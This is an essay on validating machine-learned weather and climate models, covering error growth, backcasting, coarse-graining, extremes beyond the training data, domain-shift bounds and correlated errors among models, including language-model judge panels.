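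In all four models, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. Their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometers, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the simulation's spread and stayed below it. The other three models began with about as much spread as the simulation, and that spread was already near its maximum, so this test could not show whether they would amplify a tiny error.

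Chen and colleagues also tracked how the wind's energy moved between scales. In the simulation, small scales lost energy over the five days, consistent with the expected transfer to larger ones. NeuralGCM showed a similar loss, though it started with too little energy at small scales. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy but did not transfer it properly. In GenCast and AIFS, energy built up at small scales, perhaps because both models add random noise independently at each point. The test used a single starting date, so it is hard to know how general these results are.

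### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, looked for the cause of the missing butterfly effect by training networks to run the weather backward. They trained one network to predict the next day's weather from today's and another to predict the previous day's:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = N_1(x(t)), \qquad x(t-\Delta t) = N_2(x(t))$$

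The two networks had the same design, loss function and training data, and differed only in that the second swapped the inputs and target outputs. By taking each prediction as its next input, the second network could produce a "backcast" reaching many days into the past.

A simulation of the atmosphere can't run backward in time for long, because small errors quickly grow too large. Heat flow, for example, smooths out ripples in temperature, and narrow ripples fade much faster than wide ones. If a ripple shrinks by a factor of 10 in an hour, one half as wide shrinks by a factor of 10,000. With time reversed, the narrow ripple grows by that factor, so a rounding error of a millionth of a degree would become a hundredth of a degree after an hour and 100 degrees after two. Friction and mixing have a similar effect throughout the atmosphere.

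The networks remained numerically stable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues counted a prediction as skillful while its departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. On ERA5, the forecasts stayed skillful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days. The results were similar when they trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate simulation, although the gap between forecasts and backcasts was larger. The networks did not reproduce the butterfly effect either forward or backward in time.

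They then turned to a much simpler system, known as Lorenz 96, for which they could have perfect data. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which stand for small-scale processes such as clouds. With the usual settings, the equations are

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2}) - X_i + 20 - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt} = -100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1}) - 10\,Y_{i,j} + X_i$$

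The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ are damping, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks on this system, six to forecast and six to backcast. Each network took either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables as input, and predicted one, five or ten time steps of the numerical solver ahead (or back). To keep the test cases independent, they separated the starting points by more than 100 times the time a tiny error takes to grow substantially.

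Like the weather models, the networks given only the slow variables at ten-step intervals forecast well, could backcast, and lacked the butterfly effect. The networks given every variable at every step behaved like the real system. Their backcasts diverged and tiny errors grew rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The reason seems to be how fast errors grow. In the slow variables, the growth rate of tiny errors in the network with the coarsest data was about one-eighth of the rate in the true system. An error that grows about 3,000-fold in the true system grows less than threefold in that network over the same time.

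Huawei had released four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues could use it for a test on real weather. They ran each version continuously without retraining it. The 24-hour version was skillful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. But small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version, and the smallest grew fastest, much as they do in a simulation.

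### Coarse data as a cause of accuracy

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute all these results to coarse-graining, the removal of small scales, fast changes or whole variables from the training data. ERA5 doesn't resolve individual clouds, and the training data for a network with a 24-hour step omit the development of an afternoon thunderstorm. The network can still learn the average effect of thunderstorms on the next day's large-scale weather, but it doesn't represent the storms themselves, where errors would grow and spread.

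Modelers are used to finer grids usually improving a simulation, because they reduce numerical error and the need for parameterizations, a major source of uncertainty. A network has no explicit cloud parameterizations to remove, so more detail may bring fast-growing errors without that benefit.

The Lorenz 96 experiments are good evidence against the rival explanation that networks lack the butterfly effect because training on squared error blurs their forecasts. All twelve networks were trained on squared error, and the ones with complete data still amplified tiny errors. GenCast doesn't blur much, yet it lacks the effect. Errors in reanalysis can't be the whole explanation either, since neither PlaSim nor Lorenz 96 involves observations.

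The Pangu-Weather result is harder to interpret because a nine-day forecast takes 9 rounds with the 24-hour version and 216 with the 1-hour version, and each round adds new error. These added errors could account for much of the lost skill even if coarse-graining had no effect on how errors grow. The Lorenz 96 experiments are more convincing here because they vary the variables as well as the time step.

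The rapid error growth in the 1-hour version may also be partly an artifact. That version produces too much variation at the smallest scales and can behave unrealistically near the poles, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out of their main measurements. In simulations, errors grow fastest where it is raining, but in this version they did not necessarily do so. In Lorenz 96, networks without the fast variables mostly failed to show the butterfly effect even at the shortest time step, so a shorter step alone might not restore it in a model trained on ERA5. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim it is the real effect.

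### Whether to demand the physics anyway

One weather model can forecast better than another while behaving less like the atmosphere. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather amplifies small errors less realistically than the 1-hour version, but its forecasts are useful for more than four times as long. If the coarse-graining explanation is right, its less realistic error growth is part of why it is more accurate. This is an unusually clear example of Parker's earlier argument that making a model more realistic need not make it fitter for its purpose.

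Meteorologists have made similar trade-offs before. Many simulations use equations that leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because the small, fast motions missing from the training data strongly affect the weather.

A model can also get some physical behavior right and some wrong. Pangu-Weather turned the wind correctly around a new low, and its hurricanes died out in dry air, but it gets the growth of tiny errors wrong. That is probably acceptable for predicting where next week's storms will be, but not for deciding whether to pay for better weather satellites, because the value of better observations depends on how fast small errors grow. In a model without the butterfly effect, every improvement in the observations would appear to lengthen the forecast as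 much as the last one did.

Held-out scores are good evidence about the quantity they measure, in conditions like those of the test. But often nobody can run such a test for the use that matters, which is another, more general reason to demand fidelity. Parker's example is a program that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Engineers don't want to wait for an accident to test it, so they check how well it predicts the spread of other substances in other places. The check is useful only if there is reason to think that success there carries over to the reactor, and shared physics is usually the best reason available. For a learned model, evidence of realistic physical behavior may have to provide that reason, for instance when forecasters need to predict a storm stronger than any on record.

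Validation matters most for learned models that imitate climate simulations. Developers often train these models on data averaged over about 100 kilometers, and sometimes over a whole day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research in which simple data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to an outside influence. A climate model trained on averaged data could score well on held-out years from today's climate and still respond wrongly to more carbon dioxide.

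## Track records and what happens when conditions change

A weather model's track record keeps growing after its developers finish testing it, because every day brings new forecasts and outcomes. People who trust a model for its past success argue that it was right about most earlier cases, so it will probably be right about the next one. They are also assuming, without saying so, that the next case resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter.

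A model's overall track record can mislead when conditions are unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A forecaster who chose a model by its overall record would have chosen the less accurate one for Khanun.

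### Three hundred successes

Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$.)

The limit applies only to cases of the kind they tested. Suppose 5% of the cases in actual use are of some other kind. The model might fail on every one of those, so the limit on its overall failure rate is

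$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%$$

More trials of the old kind would hardly help. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the first term would be about 0.01%, but the total would still be about 5%. A reason to believe that the model fails on at most a tenth of the untested cases would help much more, because it would lower the total to about 1.5%. The 300 trials can't provide that reason, but for a simulation, theory often can. For example, an engineer knows that the viscosity of water doesn't depend on the shape of the hull.

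### A bound with an unknown term

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general result in 2010, for models that sort cases into two classes. Let $S$ be the source, the population that the training and test cases came from, and $T$ the target, the population the model will meet in use. For any model $h$ in a given family, such as all networks of a certain design, the error rates satisfy

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

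Any two models in the family disagree on some share of cases, and $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference in that share between the source and the target for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $e_S + e_T$ that any single model in the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On target cases, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most $d$ higher than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $d$ gives the bound.

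Developers can measure $e_S$ on held-out cases and estimate $d$ from new inputs alone. But to estimate $\lambda$, they need correct answers from the target, which they usually don't have.

Suppose a sensor reads 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days, and half of all days are wet. A model that predicts rain whenever the sensor reads 1 is always right. Then a technician replaces the sensor and reverses the wires. Half the readings are still 1, so the inputs look the same and $d$ is zero, but the model is now always wrong. Any rule that works with one sensor fails with the other, so $\lambda$ is 1. Nobody could detect the change from the readings alone, but someone who knew the wires had been reversed would expect the model to fail.

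Scientists have generally relied on background theory to argue that $\lambda$ is small. For climate, *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that warming changes the inputs but not the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved in every season and will still be conserved in a warmer world. This argument works only if the inputs include everything relevant. If a network isn't given the carbon dioxide concentration, the same temperatures and humidity could lead to different outcomes in 1980 and 2080.

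Theory gives a simulation more support than this, because well-tested equations are a good candidate for $h^*$ and the simulation solves those equations. For a network, a small $\lambda$ means only that some set of weights would work in both conditions. Training may have found a different set that fits the old cases equally well. The bound accounts for this possibility through $d$, but for a flexible family of networks $d$ can be so large that the bound is useless.

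### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of the hidden premise, because the equations of motion don't change at a historical maximum, but a learned model's behavior might. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the heat record. They defined cold and wind records the same way. They found 162,751 cases in 2020 that broke a heat record, 32,991 that broke a cold record and 53,345 that broke a wind record. A case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

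One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of the IFS. Over all of 2020, the learned models were mostly more accurate, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate than HRES on temperature. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

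The learned models predicted too few records and generally underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES's errors for cold records were nearly constant whatever the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

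A test restricted to extreme outcomes can be misleading because it leaves out false alarms. Someone who forecast a record every day would do well on the days when records were set. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues checked for it by counting false alarms as well as misses. They also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES was still ahead.

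### Whether the comparison was fair

The meteorologist Leonardo Olivetti told Carbon Brief that the three learned models are an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Each produces a single forecast. GraphCast was trained on squared error, which favors the average outcome, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on absolute error, which favors the median. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average would have errors that grow with the margin.

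Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 39 °C. The average and the median are both 38 °C, so a model that correctly forecasts either one will be 2 degrees too low if the high is 40 and 4 degrees too low if it is 42. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence of a cap.

This objection doesn't apply to the check in which they chose cases by forecast. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the choice of reference data also matters. When they repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records with ERA5 as the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference. The same reversal occurred when they considered only heat records that both kinds of model had predicted. HRES still had smaller errors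 in predicting how strong record winds would be with either reference.

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so testers can check how much probability they gave to a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble of simulations. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when they used readings from 5,778 weather stations as the reference. The simulations then missed 62% to 63% of records entirely, and the learned ensembles missed 50% to 52%.

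Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 behind these forecasts had been trained on data through 2021. Some of the records may therefore have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by counting records against all years through 2021. With ERA5 as the reference, all four learned ensembles they tested still beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Their results for wind were mixed.

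For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage even grew as the margin increased, but much of this came from avoiding false alarms. In two-day forecasts, ECMWF's ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Only 28 such records occurred, and WeatherNext 2 did worse on those than the simulations.

Zhang and colleagues' general conclusion therefore seems too strong, at least for temperature. However, the newer results come mostly from a single year, and a local record can fall within the range of a global model's training data.

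### Storms missing from the training data

In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the models' training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Qiang Sun and colleagues, whose study produced this finding, attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and call the effect translocation. Meteorologists used their theory of storms to recognize that this one developed like the earlier ones, but it is much easier to find a suitable precedent after a good forecast than before one.

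In an experiment published in 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether a model could forecast gray swans, events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model from Nvidia, without the strongest tropical cyclones. The version trained with those storms removed worldwide could not forecast Category 5 cyclones, the most intense kind. When the storms were removed from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins.

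This is better evidence about extrapolation than a comparison of GraphCast with HRES, because the versions of FourCastNet differed only in their training data. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so an overall score would not have shown which one was trained without strong storms.

One recent model seems to do better. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, which takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. Its training data excluded the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. StormGen also produced close counterparts to Harvey from a single hour of rain.

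But Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen both the early rain and an instruction to generate storms of an extreme type, which they had defined from the training data. The result shows that a network can produce rainfall beyond its training examples when instructed to, which is useful for testing flood defenses. A forecasting network, though, has to recognize such a storm without that instruction, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance that a storm will be extreme.

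### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

A model can have a good track record for one feature of a storm and a poor one for another. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. They used tracking software to find the storm in each ensemble member, then calculated how much probability the ensemble gave to the storm's actual positions. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so for 78%.

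FGN and GenCast made peak winds too weak, while the average bias of ECMWF's ensemble was below 10%. Developers had fine-tuned both learned models on the operational analysis, which has stronger storms than ERA5, but the storms they forecast were still about as weak as those in ERA5. This fault may remain from the models' original training.

The weak storms were otherwise fairly realistic. In real cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the operational analysis, even though FGN's training scored each variable separately. A forecaster might therefore be able to correct the wind speeds without distrusting everything else about the storm.

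The difference between tracks and peak winds makes sense physically. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and the training data contain examples of those winds for every day since 1979. Extreme peak winds are rare, and ERA5 underestimates them. An official planning an evacuation would have good reason to use FGN to judge which coast is at risk, but not whether a building there will survive.

Even the result for tracks may not hold for every learned model. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American ensemble of simulations predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles tested. The two benchmarks used different models, seasons and scores, so they don't directly contradict each other.

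### Climates that nobody has observed

Climate scientists need to estimate how warm and wet each region will be in 2050 long before anyone can check the estimates. A climate model can have a track record only for past climates, so researchers have tried several substitutes for the future observations they lack.

One test is to compare models with the warming that has already happened. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) tested NeuralGCM and ACE2, a fully learned model of the atmosphere. The study ran each model for decades with observed sea temperatures and sea ice, then compared the regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. Both models reproduced the faster warming of the Arctic. They also matched the warming high above the tropics, which physics-based models exaggerate, but they underestimated the rise in extreme heat in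 the southwestern United States.

This is an impressive result for models trained to predict only hours or days ahead. ACE2 even did better than NeuralGCM in some respects, although NeuralGCM has a physical solver. But the models had trained on much of the same period, and the sea temperatures supplied to them contained a good deal of the warming. NeuralGCM receives no information about greenhouse gases, so a good match can't show that it would respond correctly to more of them.

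Researchers can also give a model conditions that are absent from the record. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did this with the 2017 storm that struck California's Oroville Dam. It altered the starting conditions to represent a warmer future and treated a physics-based simulation as the truth. Within 24 hours, two of the learned models had lost almost all the difference the warming should have made. Those models are now old. One had the same basic design as ACE2, but ACE2 receives sea temperatures and carbon dioxide throughout a run, which may help it retain the warming.

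A third kind of test uses emulators, networks trained to reproduce the output of climate simulations. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four emulators on some scenarios for future emissions and tested them on others. When the scenario left out of training had the lowest emissions, one emulator's temperature errors rose by 30% to 135%, depending on the simulation it imitated, while another's hardly changed. When the scenario left out lay between others in the training data, errors mostly stayed about the same or fell. This suggests most of the emulators could interpolate between scenarios but had trouble going beyond them. The scenarios may also differ in how hard they are to predict, which would affect the comparison.

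Stanley-Clamp and colleagues deal with that problem by using seasons as a substitute for climate change. They train one network on winter and another on summer, test both on summer, and divide the first network's error by the second's. A season that is hard to predict raises both errors, so the ratio mainly measures the harm done by the change in conditions. Across 336 networks that replace the parameterizations in a climate model, the ratio tended to grow with the difference between the seasons.

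They also fitted a physical formula for radiation, with 38 adjustable parameters, to summer data. The formula lost the least accuracy in other seasons, but it was less accurate than the networks in summer. A set of smaller networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies, fell between the formula and the other networks on both measures. Here theory helped by dividing the problem into parts that work the same way all year, though each part was still learned.

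The seasonal test uses changes that really happen. In a separate experiment, 200 small networks predicted monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better under a change of season also performed better under the change from the 1980s to recent years. But relying on the test still means inferring from past changes to a larger one.

In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) combine several such tests into a benchmark for physics-based, learned and hybrid climate models. They say that physical laws must substitute for the test nobody can run. Before a model receives a score, it must pass checks based on physics. For example, its energy budget must nearly balance when nothing disturbs the climate. If carbon dioxide is quadrupled, land must warm more than ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. Some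 established physics-based models fail some of these checks, so using physical equations does not guarantee that a model will pass.

The benchmark then compares models with observations made since 2015, which developers of learned models may not use for training. Most current physics-based models were tuned before then, so the period is a fair test for them too. In an idealized calculation with one simulation standing in for the real world, adding the years from 2015 to 2025 halved the variance of the predicted warming by 2050. But the observed warming is a single number, so a worse model can match it by luck. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore use it to identify models that are inconsistent with the real climate, not to rank them.

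For larger changes, the benchmark uses the distant past, including the last ice age, and "perfect model" experiments, in which a developer trains a network on the historical part of a climate simulation and has it predict the simulation's future. The prediction can be checked immediately, so developers can build a track record for the network on several simulated climates that respond differently to carbon dioxide. That record would support trust in the network's forecast for the real world only if the real climate resembles the simulated ones in the respects that matter, and the main reason to think it does is the physics in the simulations.

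## Agreement between models as evidence

Climate scientists can't yet check a prediction for 2050, but they can check whether other models agree with it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes the biologist Richard Levins's classic reason for valuing such agreement: "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications reach the same result, the simplifications probably aren't responsible for it.

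Suppose twenty climate simulations use different cloud formulas and different grids, and all predict warming when carbon dioxide rises. Modelers doubt all the cloud formulas. They have far better evidence that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation and that energy is conserved, and all twenty simulations include that physics. Since the simulations predict warming despite their differences, the shared physics is the best explanation for that result.

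This argument works only if the models' doubtful parts vary and their shared core has independent support. The standard objection is that the doubtful parts vary less than one would expect from the number of models. Climate centers borrow code from one another, use similar grids and tune to the same observations. If all twenty simulations left out the same feedback, they could all agree and still be wrong.

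Schuster and Boge add that methods should disagree when there is reason to. They discuss methods for explaining neural networks, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the network. In one study they cite, several kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or had random weights. Agreement between such maps is poor evidence, because they would have agreed even for an untrained network. The equivalent check for forecasts is how often models agree when they are wrong.

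### What ten models are worth

Suppose each of $N$ models has errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of their average combines $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

Averaging ten models divides the error variance by ten if their errors are independent, but if each pair of errors has correlation $r=0.6$, the variance falls only to $0.6+0.04=0.64$ of its original value. The ten models then reduce variance only as much as $1/0.64\approx1.6$ independent ones would. Adding more models with the same correlation can raise that number to at most $1/0.6\approx1.7$. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for yes-or-no votes.

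The formula can still overstate the evidence from agreement, because a constant error that every model shares doesn't affect the correlation. If ten thermometers all read 2 degrees high and otherwise fluctuate independently, $r$ is zero, but their average is still 2 degrees high.

### Training data as the shared core

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi have different designs, but their developers trained all three on ERA5, so their agreement may show only that ERA5 contains a certain pattern. That agreement is useful evidence about large-scale winds, where observations support ERA5, but it is much weaker evidence about typhoon strength.

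In their study of record-breaking weather, Zhang and colleagues looked for shared errors by recording whether each model's two-day forecast broke the local record. They found that the results were positively correlated across all the learned models, and took this to mean that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because of biases in their common training data.

The correlation doesn't establish that by itself, because two perfect forecasts would both follow the weather and so would also be correlated. The stronger evidence is that the learned models generally underestimated records, so averaging them would leave much of the error in place. But even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would produce some of that error.

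### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easier to measure on multiple-choice tests, where researchers can count how often two models pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when from different companies.

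Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by measuring how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. On average, pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than these rates predicted.

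The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models can be marked as sharing an error when they all answered correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers. This is a particular concern for the strongest models, which make so few errors that a handful of bad questions could account for a large share of them.

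Developers often have several language models judge another model's output and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Both studies used the formula above to convert the correlations between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges.

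| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

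When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human readers 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would, when unanimous, have matched it about 99.99% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation among leading models barely changed after allowing for how hard the questions were for the open-weight models. The cause is unclear. Reinforcement learning was one possible cause, but the correlation fell slightly when Hossain and colleagues applied it to three small models. Another is shared training text, which *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives as the reason four language models made very similar errors about 300 writing systems.

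A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly by majority vote, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote.

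Forecasts of world events show an even higher correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone tends to get a surprising event wrong. This affects human forecasters too, yet their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from other research, however, and probably from different questions.

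### Equal scores, different answers

Learned models can also agree too little. Networks that score the same on a held-out test can give very different answers in new conditions, because the training and test data don't determine which network is right. This problem is known as underspecification.

Grote and colleagues mention networks that learned to classify disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. Suppose that at one hospital a visible sign of disease, $x_1$, and a mark in the margin, $x_2$, always occur together. Both are 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. Then every model of the form

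$$\hat{y}=a x_1+(1-a)x_2$$

is perfect at that hospital, whatever the value of $a$. At a hospital where nobody marks the images, a sick patient has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so the prediction is $a$. A model with $a=1$ detects the disease and a model with $a=0$ misses it, and no test at the first hospital could have told them apart.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

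Climate models with different cloud formulas can match past warming about equally well and still disagree about future warming. Modelers can often trace the disagreement to the cloud formulas and look for observations that would help settle it. Two neural networks can disagree in the same way when they differ only in their random starting weights, but then there is no comparable assumption to investigate.

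Disagreement between retrained networks is still a useful warning, but agreement is less informative. If the mark in the margin is easier to learn than the disease, every network may learn the mark instead, and they will all agree on the same wrong diagnoses at the second hospital.

Designing a better test requires deciding which changes should leave a network's answer the same. Schuster and Boge discuss this in connection with a manuscript by Florian Boge, Michael Krämer and Christian Zeitnitz that has "theory-freedom-robustness trade-off" in its title. Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz define robustness as insensitivity to certain kinds of change in a network's inputs, design, training or testing conditions. Robustness can't require insensitivity to every change, because a network used to find anomalies has to respond to subtle changes.

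The search for new particles shows why freedom from theory and robustness might conflict. A physicist may want a network to flag unusual collisions without telling it which particle to look for, so that the search doesn't depend on a theory that could be wrong. If ten networks flag the same collision, they may have found a new particle or a quirk of the detector. To tell which, the physicist needs a theory of the detector and of the known particles. The less of that theory goes into the search, the harder it is to say which variations would make the agreement meaningful.

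### Differences that would make agreement count

Using models from different companies is a poor way to get independent errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge, from different model families, made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

For a more direct measure, Tieman and Markou compressed two models' responses together and checked how much space this saved over compressing them separately. Shared patterns increase the saving. After correcting for how often each character occurred, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

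Adding weaker models to a panel makes its judgments more independent but its majority vote less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to far more independent judges than the panel of three leading models, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three.

WP-MIP, a comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, is the best place to look for useful differences between weather models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe ten physical models, six learned ones and three hybrids. The protocol calls for 122 ten-day forecasts from each model, one starting every three days through 2024, a year chosen to avoid the learned models' training periods. In one set, each center starts from its own estimate of the current weather, and in another, every center starts from ECMWF's. The organizers score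 the forecasts against estimates from five centers, because a center's own estimate tends to favor its own model.

The six learned models are less varied than one might expect of six models. Developers trained five of them on ERA5 and all six to minimize squared error, and three closely follow GraphCast's design. Most also share an error in which their forecasts for about five kilometers up become steadily colder over the ten days. The physical models' errors are more varied. Most of those models' forecasts stay steady, while one model's cool substantially and two models' warm slightly.

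The learned model from DWD, the German weather service, is the only one not trained on ERA5, and its temperature error stays steady. This suggests that training on different data can remove a shared error. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suspect a temperature mismatch between ERA5 and the fine-tuning data. But the DWD model also has a finer grid, a shorter time step and no training on multi-step forecasts, so its training data may not be the whole explanation.

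Training objectives also affect the kinds of error a model makes. The Chinese weather agency tuned its model on forecasts up to ten days ahead. That model has the lowest temperature errors after day seven, but it achieves them by smoothing away unpredictable features, some of them thousands of kilometers across. DWD trained its model only on three-hour forecasts, and it keeps much more detail but loses accuracy faster. Because the two models make different kinds of error, consulting both gives a forecaster some protection against being misled by either.

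A hybrid adds less independent evidence than its physics might suggest. WP-MIP's hybrids repeatedly pull the simulation's large-scale weather toward a learned model's forecast and leave the smaller scales to the physics. The Canadian hybrid inherited its guiding model's cooling. When a hybrid and its guiding model agree about next week's large-scale winds, much of that agreement comes from this repeated adjustment.

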